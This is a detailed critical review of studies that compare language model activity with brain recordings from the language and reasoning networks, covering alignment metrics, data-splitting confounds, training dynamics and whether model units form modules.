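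The same applies to the searches for language and reasoning units. To support a claim about how a whole model is organized, researchers would need to use at least two methods to select sets of units of equal size, run the same ablation tests on each set, and get the same pattern of results.

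## How fit to the brain's language network changes during training

Brain alignment measures how well a model's activity predicts recordings from the language network. It improves very early in training, at about the time the model learns grammar, then stops improving even as the model gets better at reasoning and at questions about the world. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) take this as evidence that the language network mainly handles formal competence. They may be right about the timing, but other evidence suggests that alignment depends more on word meanings than on grammar.

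### How researchers measure brain alignment

Researchers record people's brain activity as they read or listen to language, then give the same text to a model. For each voxel or electrode, a ridge regression finds the weights w that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ · w)² + λ|w|²

Here yᵢ is the brain's response to sentence i and xᵢ is the model's activity for that sentence. The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then use the fitted weights to predict responses to new sentences and calculate the correlation r between the predicted and recorded responses.

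Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the highest achievable value, called the noise ceiling, researchers usually test how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. They then divide by it:

normalized score = r / noise ceiling

One dataset that AlKhamissi and colleagues use has a ceiling of 0.559, so a raw correlation of 0.28 gives a normalized score of 0.28 / 0.559, or about 0.50. Another dataset has a ceiling of 0.086, so a raw correlation of 0.043 gives the same score.

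Dividing by such a low ceiling also magnifies small errors. An error of 0.01 in the raw correlation changes the normalized score by 0.12 in the second dataset but only 0.02 in the first. Scores can exceed 1. The final version of SmolLM2-360M, a small model the researchers also tested, scored 1.05 on short written passages and 0.05 on one set of spoken stories. Its average over five datasets was 0.54, far from either score.

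### Near-perfect scores and stricter tests

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one set, meaning that it reached the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could predict the recordings given their noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also fitted the brain better, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that the brain also works by prediction.

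According to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), these results depended on how the researchers divided the data. The original study randomly assigned sentences to the training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both. Brain signals recorded close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can therefore do well on a test sentence just by matching it to nearby training sentences.

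To show how much it matters how the data are split, Hadidi and colleagues built a comparison model that contained no information about language. It only gave similar values to moments close together in the same passage, sentence or story. With random splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, its score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

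With these stricter splits, models that predicted the next word better no longer reliably fitted the brain better once the researchers excluded two simple models that ignore context. On the written passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers fitted best with random splits, but its middle layers fitted best with the stricter ones.

Even with stricter splits, the position of a word or sentence, word rate and, for the passages, fixed word meanings together accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL could predict in each dataset. But position may partly reflect linguistic processing, because in one dataset activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as its meaning builds up.

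The criticism applies to these three datasets, not to the whole field. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agrees with it but points out that many other groups already held out continuous stretches of text. Some larger studies with natural stories still found that models that were better at predicting the next word fitted the brain better.

### Alignment levels off early

AlKhamissi and colleagues, including Schrimpf, used stricter splits when they studied training. They tested eight models from the Pythia family, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and have public checkpoints, or versions saved throughout training. They compared 34 checkpoints over about 300 billion tokens. At each one, they used the sentence localizer described earlier to select 128 units, then measured how well those units predicted brain activity in five datasets.

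Brain alignment was no better than before training until the models had seen about 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked at about 2 to 8 billion tokens, and stayed level or declined slightly after that. The curves looked similar for models of very different sizes.

The researchers measured formal competence with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, the grammar tests used in the ablation experiments, and functional competence with six tests of science knowledge, social and physical reasoning, and common sense. They compared these scores with brain alignment only in the five largest models, because the smaller ones did no better than chance on many of the functional tests. Formal competence levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept rising.

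AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to predict alignment from each kind of test score, using ten divisions of the checkpoints. Formal competence predicted alignment significantly better, and did so in every comparison (W = 0.0, p < 0.002).

The researchers also tested SmolLM2-360M at 16 checkpoints between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens. They expected alignment and formal competence to stay level while functional competence rose. From the first checkpoint to the last, the average scores changed as follows:

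| Measure | 250 billion tokens | 4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Brain alignment | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Formal competence | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Functional competence | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Alignment and functional competence rose by almost the same amount. Across all 16 checkpoints, the listed averages for alignment have a correlation of about 0.7 with those for functional competence, but only about 0.1 with those for formal competence. These figures are rough, because formal competence hardly varied and some of the functional averages don't match the individual scores listed beside them. But the results for this model don't support the claim that alignment follows formal competence more closely than functional competence.

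### Untrained models and model size

The internal activity of an untrained model, whose weights are random, still predicts brain activity to some extent. On the written passages, holding out whole topics for testing instead of random sentences halved the raw score of trained models and reduced that of untrained models even more. Untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones.

AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the way a transformer combines information from several tokens. In their experiments on a single untrained block, attention together with information about each token's position gave the best fit.

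Position and word rate may be a simpler explanation for why untrained models predict brain responses. Hadidi and colleagues found that these two features accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict in each of their three datasets. An untrained network can pass on this information without processing language in a brain-like way. AlKhamissi and colleagues' five datasets included the same three, so their untrained models may have benefited in the same way.

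Larger Pythia models did not fit the brain better, and average alignment declined from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies often used a layer's entire activity, which gives the regression more inputs in a larger model, and that alone can raise the score. Selecting 128 units from every model removes this advantage, and selecting 1,024 or 4,096 units hardly changed the ranking. However, a larger model might spread the relevant information over more units, so size could still help when researchers use all of a model's activity.

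### Whether grammar drives the rise

Brain alignment and grammar performance can rise and level off together without one causing the other, because a model learns many things early in training, including grammar, common word meanings and which words occur together. If alignment depended only on word meanings, and the model learned most of them in the first few billion tokens, the alignment curve would still match the grammar curve.

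Most of the 34 checkpoints also add little information, because they come after brain alignment and grammatical ability have levelled off. The main evidence is a single match in timing between the two, repeated in models trained on the same text.

Test difficulty also affects when scores level off. A small model can do well on the BLiMP grammar test early in training, but science questions are much harder. Scores on a harder grammar test might keep rising after alignment levels off, and scores on an easy enough reasoning test might level off early.

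AlKhamissi and colleagues report that alignment emerges before formal competence, which is another problem for the causal claim. They suggest that grammar tests may hide early progress because each item is scored as either right or wrong. For example, a model that at first assigns the correct sentence 100 times less probability than the incorrect one, and later only slightly less, scores zero on that item both times. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could check it by tracking the difference in probability instead of accuracy.

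Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) make the link with grammar more specific in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*. Because language depends more on the left side of the brain, they compared how well ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B predicted activity in each hemisphere, using fMRI recordings of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. As training progressed, the model began to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right.

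This difference emerged as the model began to succeed on two grammar tests and write well-formed sentences. It did not follow scores on arithmetic, science questions or common-sense reasoning, or the ability to recognize correctly nested brackets, which requires keeping track of structure but involves no words. The same pattern appeared in two Pythia models, and results were similar with French and Chinese speakers.

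Comparing the two hemispheres controls for anything that improves predictions equally on both sides. But the model may learn word meanings at the same time as grammar, and the left hemisphere could respond more strongly to meaning too.

*Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) offers a different explanation. Across Pythia checkpoints, layers whose activity had lower geometric curvature fitted language regions better, even after the researchers controlled for layer and training progress. Controlling for progress strengthens the result because everything tends to change during training. But this evidence is also correlational, and the researchers call for interventions to test the explanation.

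### The contribution of word meanings

More direct evidence comes from testing which information is enough to reproduce a trained model's predictions. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested this for GPT2-XL and the written passages. They started with the length and position of each sentence, then added more complex information step by step. To represent sentence structure, they averaged the model's activity over 100 sentences with the same structure but different content. The table shows how much the simpler information accounted for of the variance predicted by GPT2-XL in the dataset's two experiments.

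| Information included | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also fixed word meanings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Word meanings added 42 and 29 percentage points, while sentence structure added about 4 and 5. Length and position account for the untrained model's score, so on these passages training seems to add mostly knowledge of words.

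The order of the steps favours word meanings, because information shared by several features counts towards whichever feature comes first. Hadidi and colleagues also conclude that this dataset is poorly suited to separating meaning from structure, since both are confounded with position and word rate. The small contribution of structure therefore does not prove that grammar is unimportant to the fit.

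*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reaches a similar view using stories in Mandarin, English and French. Models predicted brain activity well in all three languages. But the best-fitting layers were not the ones expected if prediction or information compression were the main cause of the fit. The researchers suggest that the fit may mostly reflect word meanings shared by models and brains.

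Formal competence includes word meanings as well as grammar, so it could explain the rise in alignment even if grammar contributes little. The evidence is much weaker for AlKhamissi and colleagues' narrower conclusion that the language network mainly encodes sentence structure and how meanings combine.

The grammar tests and the brain recordings also use different kinds of sentences. Half the sentences in BLiMP are unacceptable, but people in these brain studies mostly read or heard ordinary, acceptable language. A regression can only use differences between the sentences in its data, so it can show little about whether a model's knowledge of agreement, for example, matches anything in the brain.

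### Models trained to fit the brain badly

If alignment with the brain matters for language ability, reducing it should make a model worse at language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this on BERT, GPT-2 small and a Llama model with one billion parameters. They used fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

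The researchers trained each model further with two added goals. One part of the system learned to predict words, which kept the model's general language ability intact. Another part learned to predict brain activity from the model's activity. The researchers reversed the gradient that this second part sent back to the model, so while the second part was trained to improve its predictions, the model changed in ways that made them worse.

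For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained other models in the same way but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer matched the text. They compared only pairs in which the first model fitted the brain significantly worse but predicted words about equally well.

The models with reduced alignment did significantly worse overall on more than 200 tests of whether a simple classifier could extract linguistic information from them. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance for the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the other stories, where the training had reduced alignment less. Averaged over all the models and recordings, the differences in syntax, meaning, word formation, discourse and reasoning were not individually significant.

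Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but the comparison models may be too weak a control. Shuffled brain images have no consistent relationship with the text, so training against them removes little specific information. Training against the real images removes information that depends on the text, such as what the words mean. Losing almost any useful information about a text could lower the scores, even if that information has no special connection with the brain. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of text information that does not help predict brain activity.

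The researchers also trained models to fit the brain better. These models did better than the comparison models in every setting, but in some settings they did worse than the original models, which had no extra training.

These experiments change alignment and measure the effect on language ability. The claim about training is the reverse, that learning grammar raises alignment. Researchers could test it by removing a model's grammatical information, leaving its word meanings intact, and seeing whether brain alignment falls. They could also train models on text with scrambled word order. If alignment still rose at the usual point, grammar could not be the main cause.

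### Which features predict language regions

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) examines what kinds of information the fit depends on. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity in terms of a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features are easier to interpret than single units. For example, one responds to descriptions of places and another to informal talk about emotions.

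The researchers used activity from the middle of Gemma-2 2B to predict fMRI responses in eight people who listened to 200 sentences. They also included surprisal, which measures how unexpected the words are and reflects how hard a sentence is to process. The sparse features predicted responses in the language regions about as well as the model's original activity did.

Across 2,296 voxels in the language network, the regressions selected 828 different features, but a few were especially common. The most common responded to places and scenes. Others responded to people, emotions, questions, consequences or technical vocabulary. Two reflected how many tokens a sentence contained. Because all the sentences had the same number of words, these two probably tracked rare words, which models split into more tokens.

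Frontal language regions depended relatively more on difficulty. Surprisal alone predicted their responses fairly well, and in one frontal region the model's other features gave no significant improvement. In temporal regions, features related to content clearly improved the predictions. But features selected for a voxel in one language region worked almost as well in the others, with an average score of 0.50 across regions and 0.51 within them. This fits the earlier evidence that the language network does not have separate regions for grammar and word meaning.

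The autoencoder orders its features from general to specific, and the best predictors were mostly among the first 128 of about 32,000. This suggests that the fit depends on broad properties of the model's activity rather than on obscure details that happen to match the brain. But each voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, which could also make general features look more important than specific ones.

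None of the most common features that Lepori and colleagues describe corresponds to a grammatical rule such as agreement. The closest is a feature for possessive pronouns. This is further evidence that content and processing difficulty account for much of the fit, although 200 sentences may not vary enough in structure to reveal grammatical features. The study examined only a fully trained model, so repeating it on Pythia checkpoints between 128 million and 8 billion tokens could show which features appear as alignment rises.

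## How well language models fit reasoning regions of the brain

Language models can predict activity in the brain's language network, but there is little evidence that they fit this network better than they fit the regions people use for reasoning. Most recordings come from people reading or listening, which engages reasoning regions only weakly. When people solved logic problems in a scanner, models fitted reasoning regions at least as well as language regions, although much of that fit had a simple explanation.

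### Why reading is a poor test

A fair comparison of two brain networks requires the same people, the same sentences and a separate noise ceiling for each network. In their study of training, AlKhamissi and colleagues scored only one region outside the language network, the early visual area V1. On the written passages, three Pythia models' fit to the language network rose at around 4 billion training tokens, while their fit to V1 hardly changed. Learning from text therefore doesn't improve predictions everywhere in the brain. But V1 handles basic visual features, so it is not a useful comparison for reasoning.

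The paper gives two reasons for leaving out the multiple demand and theory of mind networks. First, the text in public datasets doesn't reliably engage them. One passage begins "Accordions produce sound with bellows", which a reader can understand without solving a problem. As a result, responses in these networks vary a lot between people, which lowers the noise ceiling. Second, studies of the multiple demand network usually present hard and easy problems in separate blocks and record one response per block type, but a regression needs a response to each item.

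When the noise ceiling is low, even a good model gets a low raw correlation, and small errors change the normalized score a lot. So a low raw score in a reasoning region doesn't show that the model lacks reasoning, and the normalized score may be too uncertain to support any conclusion.

The usual ceiling also includes only responses that people share. If two people draw different inferences from a story, their reasoning regions may respond differently, and the ceiling treats that difference as noise. Playing the same story to one person several times would avoid this, as long as the person reasons similarly each time.

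A model's high prediction score in a reasoning region can be misleading too. *Far from the Shallow* (2025) reports that ordinary model activity predicts brain activity mainly through shallow linguistic features, which mask a smaller contribution from reasoning. When the researchers isolated the part of the model's activity related to reasoning, it predicted brain activity beyond the classical language areas. Its effect peaked at about 350 to 400 milliseconds, later than the effects of vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

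### Regions that respond to concepts

Models also fit some regions that hardly respond to language as such. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used scans of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts, such as "bird". Each concept appeared in sentences, in pictures and in clouds of related words. For each voxel, the researchers calculated how consistently it responded to the same concepts in the three formats:

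C = ⅓ [r(S, P) + r(S, W) + r(W, P)]

S, P and W are lists of the voxel's average responses to the 180 concepts presented as sentences, pictures and word clouds, respectively, and r is the correlation between two lists. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in every format will have a high C.

The researchers tested 15 models, including some that accept images. Across 360 brain areas, models predicted responses better where consistent voxels were more common, with a correlation of 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. These correlations were partly due to less noisy signals in those areas. When the researchers divided the prediction scores by each area's noise ceiling, the correlations fell to 0.46 for sentences and 0.63 for word clouds.

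The clearest case is a region on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds slightly more to non-words than to sentences. Models predicted voxels there better when the voxels' responses were more consistent (r = 0.33), but a voxel's preference for sentences was almost uncorrelated with fit (r = 0.01). In two other regions, one overlapping the language network and one next to it, models fit responses to text better in voxels with a stronger preference for sentences (r = 0.26). Ryskina and colleagues say this agrees with earlier work by Ayesh and colleagues (2024). The result is some evidence that models fit language regions better, but only compared with nearby voxels that respond less to language.

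Ryskina and colleagues suggest that models may represent meaning independently of format. However, the written name of the concept appeared in every format, even beside the pictures, so a voxel that responded to the look of the word "bird" would also have a high C. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the region under the temporal lobe lies next to an area that specializes in written words.

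The way the researchers divided the data may also have favoured consistent voxels. Each person read four to six sentences per concept, and the researchers do not mention keeping a concept's sentences together when they made the training and test sets. If they were split up, a regression could learn a voxel's response to "bird" from some of the sentences and apply it to the others. The result also held for the word clouds, which avoid this problem because each concept contributed only one averaged response.

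These regions are still not reasoning regions, because thinking about a bird doesn't require drawing a conclusion.

### Fit while people solve logic problems

*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used brain scans of ten adults judging 70 logic problems. Thirty-six were syllogisms about made-up things, such as "all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, so Ken is pink." The other 34 required putting characters in order, for instance by speed. The people answered 86.4% of the problems correctly, while ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 71.4% and 97.1% correctly.

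The researchers took their deduction regions from an earlier review of brain imaging studies. These include several frontal areas, the posterior parietal cortex on both sides and the left basal ganglia, deep in the brain. They also used standard maps of the multiple demand and language networks. Within each map, they kept the 10% of voxels that responded most to judging a conclusion compared with reading the premises.

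The noise ceilings were almost the same in all three:

| Regions | All problems | Syllogisms | Ordering problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.257 | 0.299 | 0.280 |
| Multiple demand | 0.248 | 0.287 | 0.260 |
| Language | 0.253 | 0.293 | 0.270 |

This largely removes the difficulty with reading studies, because reasoning regions now have as much predictable signal as language regions. The ceilings are also similar to the 0.32 and 0.20 that Schrimpf and colleagues estimated for language regions in two fMRI datasets of people reading or listening.

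The models' fit depended heavily on whether the researchers analysed the two kinds of problem together:

| Problems included | Fit to deduction regions, as a share of the ceiling | Reliable differences between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | about 76% | Deduction and multiple demand above language |
| Syllogisms only | about 27% | Deduction above multiple demand and language |
| Ordering problems only | about 27% | Deduction above multiple demand |

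The 76% mostly reflects the difference between the two kinds of problem. Syllogisms and ordering problems are worded differently and produce different brain activity, so a model can predict much of the brain response just by distinguishing them. Even untrained models scored above zero when the analysis included both kinds, but close to zero within either kind. Xiao and colleagues also estimated the brain responses to each kind separately, using a different average response time for each, which may have made the responses look more distinct.

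The 27% is therefore the better measure of whether models and brains process individual problems similarly. Xiao and colleagues obtained it by dividing one correlation by another, though they call it a share of explainable variance. The actual share is the square of that ratio, about 7% within each kind and 58% for both together.

Part of this smaller fit could come from people's answers rather than their reasoning. People pressed one of two buttons to judge each conclusion but pressed nothing while reading the premises, so the selection favours voxels involved in pressing a button. The deduction regions also include the precentral gyrus, which contains the motor cortex. The researchers recorded each model's activity just before it answered "True" or "False", and this activity could help predict which button a person pressed without matching any of the reasoning.

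The comparison with language regions has a more basic flaw. The researchers chose voxels from the language map because they responded to reasoning, not because they responded more to sentences than to non-words. Language regions in the frontal lobe lie beside multiple demand regions, so some of the chosen voxels may not belong to the language network. The significance tests also compare ten models on the same ten brains, so they don't show that the differences would hold in other people.

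The syllogism result fits Kean and colleagues' earlier finding that harder syllogisms engage areas outside the multiple demand network. The study does not support the idea that models fit language regions better than reasoning regions. To show that models fit reasoning regions better, researchers would need to choose the language voxels with the sentence localizer and repeat the comparison.

### Using brain activity to correct a model

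Xiao and colleagues also used the scans to change the models' answers. They first trained a linear map W from a model's activity x to a person's brain activity y. When the model got a problem wrong and the person got it right, they moved the model's activity in the direction that made the two more similar. In simplified form, each step was

x′ = x + η · ∇S(Wx, y)

Here S measures similarity, ∇S is its gradient with respect to x, and η sets the step size. The researchers limited how far the activity could move, checked the answer every five steps, and stopped once it was correct.

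With a large enough limit, the search corrected every wrong answer in the six models tested. This is less impressive given that there were only two possible answers and the search could try scans from up to ten people. With any one person's scans, it corrected between 52% and 86% of the wrong answers. A shorter search on problems the models had already got right changed up to 37.6% of those answers to wrong ones.

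Even so, real scans worked better than random data, especially when the activity could change only slightly. Scans of the deduction regions worked better than scans of the multiple demand or language regions. An average of the successful directions improved answers to new problems in four of the six models, while random directions did not.

In another experiment, the researchers trained all ten models on the correct answers to the 70 problems, with and without the added goal of matching the brain. The goal raised accuracy on new problems by 2.2 percentage points on average, with gains from 0.5 to 6.4 points. The largest gain they report is 13.2 points, for Mistral-7B on "if P, then Q" problems and other simple logical arguments. That gain is the difference between the best of five training runs with the goal (83.7%) and the best of five without it (70.5%), so it probably overstates the usual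 benefit.

Replacing the scans with random data also improved reasoning accuracy, but by less. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra training goal itself, and the rest seems to depend on real brain activity. Although the training improved the models' reasoning, it did not consistently make them better at predicting brain activity by the usual measure.

### Models specialized for one domain

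Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, asked whether specializing a model for one domain makes it fit the matching brain region better. They made six "experts" from each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, with one expert each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made the experts both by prompting (for example, telling the model to focus on causes, inference and planning) and by fine-tuning on text from the domain.

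The experts were tested on three datasets of brain recordings, from three people listening to stories, 49 people listening to *The Little Prince*, and ten people reading passages. With three models and two methods, this gave 18 combinations. For the first dataset, the six regions came from a database that links brain locations to terms in published studies. The tests on the third dataset used five networks and left out the numerical expert.

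In each region, they ranked the experts by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it, relative to the other experts. Their main score is

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matched experts

With six experts, the average rank expected by chance is 3.5. If the matched experts ranked 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 in their own regions, their average rank would be 2, a displacement of 1.5 from chance. With five experts, the average rank expected by chance is 3.

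Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations, ranging from 0.07 to 1.56, and statistically significant in 12, or ten after correction for multiple tests. But the researchers reported each combination at its best layer and, for fine-tuning, its best adapter size, which tends to push displacement above zero. When they randomly reassigned the experts to regions and chose the best settings in the same way, average displacement was still 0.31, though this was significantly lower than the real average of 0.55 (p = 0.0002). The effect is therefore probably real, but the 18 positive results are weaker evidence for it than they would be if the settings had not been selected this way.

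The researchers also made five kinds of control model:

- models with random, untrained changes to their weights
- models fine-tuned on the same mixture of all six domains, with different samples and random starts
- models prompted to be experts in unrelated subjects, such as restoring vintage typewriters
- models fine-tuned on text in an altered style, such as pirate English
- models given a list of words from each domain but no instruction

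In 14 of the 18 combinations, the real experts scored above the 95th percentile of models trained on the mixed data. Controls matched to each method had an average displacement of 0.23 when the researchers chose the best settings for them. The prompted experts also beat the word lists in seven of nine comparisons. In the other two, both for Qwen on the stories, vocabulary alone did as well or better.

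The effect is very small in absolute terms. With all participants combined, the matched expert's correlation with brain activity was only 0.0006 to 0.0014 higher than that of the other experts, depending on the model and method. For Llama on *The Little Prince*, specialization changed accuracy across the whole brain by 0.1% with prompting and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither change was statistically reliable. An average over the whole brain would therefore miss the regional effect.

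The results for reasoning are mixed. For prompted Llama on the three-person dataset, the reasoning expert ranked first or second in the reasoning region. On the written passages, the same model's matched experts ranked above chance in four of five networks. The exception was the multiple demand network, which the researchers had paired with reasoning. The reasoning region for the stories is also broad, since its search terms included "control", "executive" and "planning".

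Displacement compares experts within a region, so it can't show whether models fit reasoning regions better or worse than language regions. A model could predict the language network far better than any other brain network and still have a high displacement.

### What fit can reveal about a model's parts

A model's fit to the brain's language network can show that the model's activity contains information that varies with the text in the same way as that network's responses. If a trained model fits much better than an untrained one, some of that information comes from learning. But fit doesn't show whether language and reasoning occupy separate parts of the model.

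When researchers use the activity of a whole layer, the regression can't even distinguish specialized units from mixed ones. Suppose R is a rotation of the layer's activity. For any activity x and regression weights w,

(Rx) · (Rw) = x · w, and |Rw| = |w|

The rotated model therefore makes the same predictions with the same penalty on its weights, so it gets an identical score. Rotating the activity in the earlier two-neuron example would give each neuron its own function without changing the fit to the brain.

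A good fit to both language and reasoning regions doesn't show whether a language model has separate units for each. One regression can predict the language network from a set of units, and another can predict the multiple demand network from the same units with different weights. A model with separate units could fit both networks just as well.

Changes in brain fit during training also do not show where in a model an ability develops. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that fit to the language network levelled off while most of their models kept improving at functional tasks. The new abilities may have developed in separate units, or in the same units without improving predictions of that network. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect fit to the multiple demand network to follow functional competence more closely, but that would not show where in the model the competence lies either.

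With the prompted experts, a prompt changes which brain region the model fits best without changing its weights, so fit depends on both how training organized the model and what the model is doing at the time.

A more informative test would select language-selective units and reasoning units separately, then use equal numbers of each to predict activity in the brain's language and reasoning networks while people read and while they reason. If each set predicted its corresponding network better, the model would hold the relevant information in at least partly separate units. Researchers would still have to disable each set to find out whether the model uses that information.

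## What specialized units would show

Han and colleagues found neurons that matter for grammar tasks but hardly for reasoning tasks. Even if later studies confirm this, the finding would not by itself show that a model contains separate modules, that intelligent systems in general tend to develop them, or that modules make a model better at reasoning.

### Crossed deficits without modules

A double dissociation doesn't prove that each task has its own module. David Plaut and Tim Shallice showed why in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), using a small neural network that learned to map written words to their meanings.

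The network represented each meaning as a set of features, and a direct pathway made a first guess at these features from a word's letters. A group of "clean-up" units then exchanged signals with the features until the guess settled into the exact meaning of a known word. Concrete words had many more features than abstract words, which gave the clean-up units more information to use. The trained network therefore relied more on clean-up for concrete words and more on the direct pathway for abstract ones.

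Damage to the direct pathway harmed performance on abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up units harmed performance on concrete words more. Every word used both parts of the network, so these results don't show that it had a separate module for each kind of word.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the network reads a word correctly if the two parts together give the word at least 7.5 points of support.

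| Damage | Concrete word (direct + clean-up) | Abstract word (direct + clean-up) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 6 = 10 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Direct pathway at half strength | 2 + 6 = 8 | 3.5 + 3 = 6.5, fails |
| Clean-up units at half strength | 4 + 3 = 7, fails | 7 + 1.5 = 8.5 |

The double dissociation is complete, although both parts support both kinds of word. It correctly indicates that the two parts differ, but it would be wrong to call one of them the module for abstract words.

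Experiments on language models can produce crossed deficits in another way, because researchers choose neurons for their effect on a task. Imagine a model without modules, in which a neuron's importance for grammar is unrelated to its importance for arithmetic. If importance follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the top 0.1% of neurons for grammar have an average importance for grammar of

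ln(1000) + 1 ≈ 7.9

The top neurons for grammar still have an average importance of only 1 for arithmetic. Disabling them would badly damage grammar but harm arithmetic no more than disabling random neurons would. The top neurons for arithmetic would show the reverse.

Han and colleagues' results rule out this extreme case. In the imaginary model, neurons chosen for one grammar task would have only average importance for the next, but disabling such neurons in the real models harmed other language tasks too. This transfer to new tasks is better evidence for modules than the double dissociation itself.

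However, transfer could also occur in a model whose specialization varies smoothly, if tasks share neurons in proportion to their similarity. The 46 tasks fall into clusters, such as agreement and arithmetic, with few tasks in between, so the neurons would appear clustered too. Researchers could check this with intermediate tasks, such as working out what "it" refers to when the grammar allows two answers and only knowledge of physical objects can decide between them. A model with modules should use its existing language and physical reasoning neurons for this task, while a model with smoothly varying specialization should rely largely on other neurons.

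The amount of damage matters too. In the invented example, removing the direct pathway completely would leave a concrete word with 6 points and an abstract word with 3, so both would fail. Damage confined to a true module should spare unrelated tasks, however severe the damage. Han and colleagues found that damage to other domains grew as they disabled more neurons. This could mean that the domains share mechanisms, but the larger sets also include neurons that were not very specific to the original task. Damaging one small set by increasing amounts would distinguish between these explanations.

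A module should also have more influence on its own parts than on the rest of the system. Han and colleagues didn't measure this, but they suggest tracing how a model's language system passes information to its reasoning systems. That would help show whether these are systems or just lists of important neurons.

### Energy costs and interference

Han and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. They note that some people process language mainly on the right side of the brain with no apparent impairment, and that children who lose a whole hemisphere to surgery can develop close-to-normal abilities. Intelligence therefore doesn't seem to require language on the left, or even two hemispheres. But virtually every healthy brain has the same broad division into specialized networks, so they reason that this division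 is more likely to be something intelligence needs.

People could also share this division just because they inherited it from common ancestors. Biologists deal with this problem by looking for traits that evolved independently in distantly related species, such as echolocation in bats and whales. Han and colleagues take a similar approach by comparing humans with language models.

Comparing language models with the brain tests whether specialization depends on pressure to save energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and it uses less when only a few of its neurons are active. Giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to keep the others inactive. A language model's training objective doesn't penalize active neurons, so if models still separate these functions, pressure to save energy isn't necessary for the separation.

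That inference is sound, because a single counterexample shows that a cause isn't necessary. But energy costs could still be part of why human brains are specialized.

Han and colleagues suggest that interference between tasks may be enough to explain specialization. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse the sentence, narrow down the suspects, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did all this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Tasks could also interfere during learning, because a change that improves one ability might weaken another.

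The mathematics of training shows when learning one task harms another. A small training step on task A changes the weights θ to θ − η g_A, where g_A is the gradient of the error on task A and η is the step size. The error on task B then becomes approximately

L_B(θ − η g_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η (g_A · g_B)

If the two tasks use entirely different weights, g_A · g_B is zero and learning A leaves B unchanged. If they share weights, the product can be negative, so that learning A makes B worse, or positive, so that learning A helps with B. Interference is therefore a reason to separate tasks only when they conflict. Han and colleagues did not measure whether grammar and reasoning conflict during training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

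Tasks can also avoid interference without using separate neurons. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, and a training step on input a adds u aᵀ to W, where u is the change in output that the step aims for, up to a scale factor. The response to another input b then changes by

(u aᵀ) b = u (a · b)

This is zero whenever a and b are at right angles, even if both involve every neuron. In the earlier two-neuron example, the directions for grammatical number and topic were (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. So interference is a reason to expect separate directions, but not necessarily separate neurons.

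The recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied fit this account. They used separate neurons for two tasks with one activation function, but only separate directions for the same tasks with another.

### How independent the models are

Bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, but language models learn from text that people wrote. People tend to write about arithmetic, motives and falling objects in different places and with different words, so a model could become specialized because human writing is already divided this way.

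Finding specialized units like those in the brain would mean that models and brains are similar partly because they deal with the same human subjects. It would not mean that models copy the brain's layout, since text contains no record of which brain regions produced it. An intelligent system with different problems to solve might be divided differently, or not at all.

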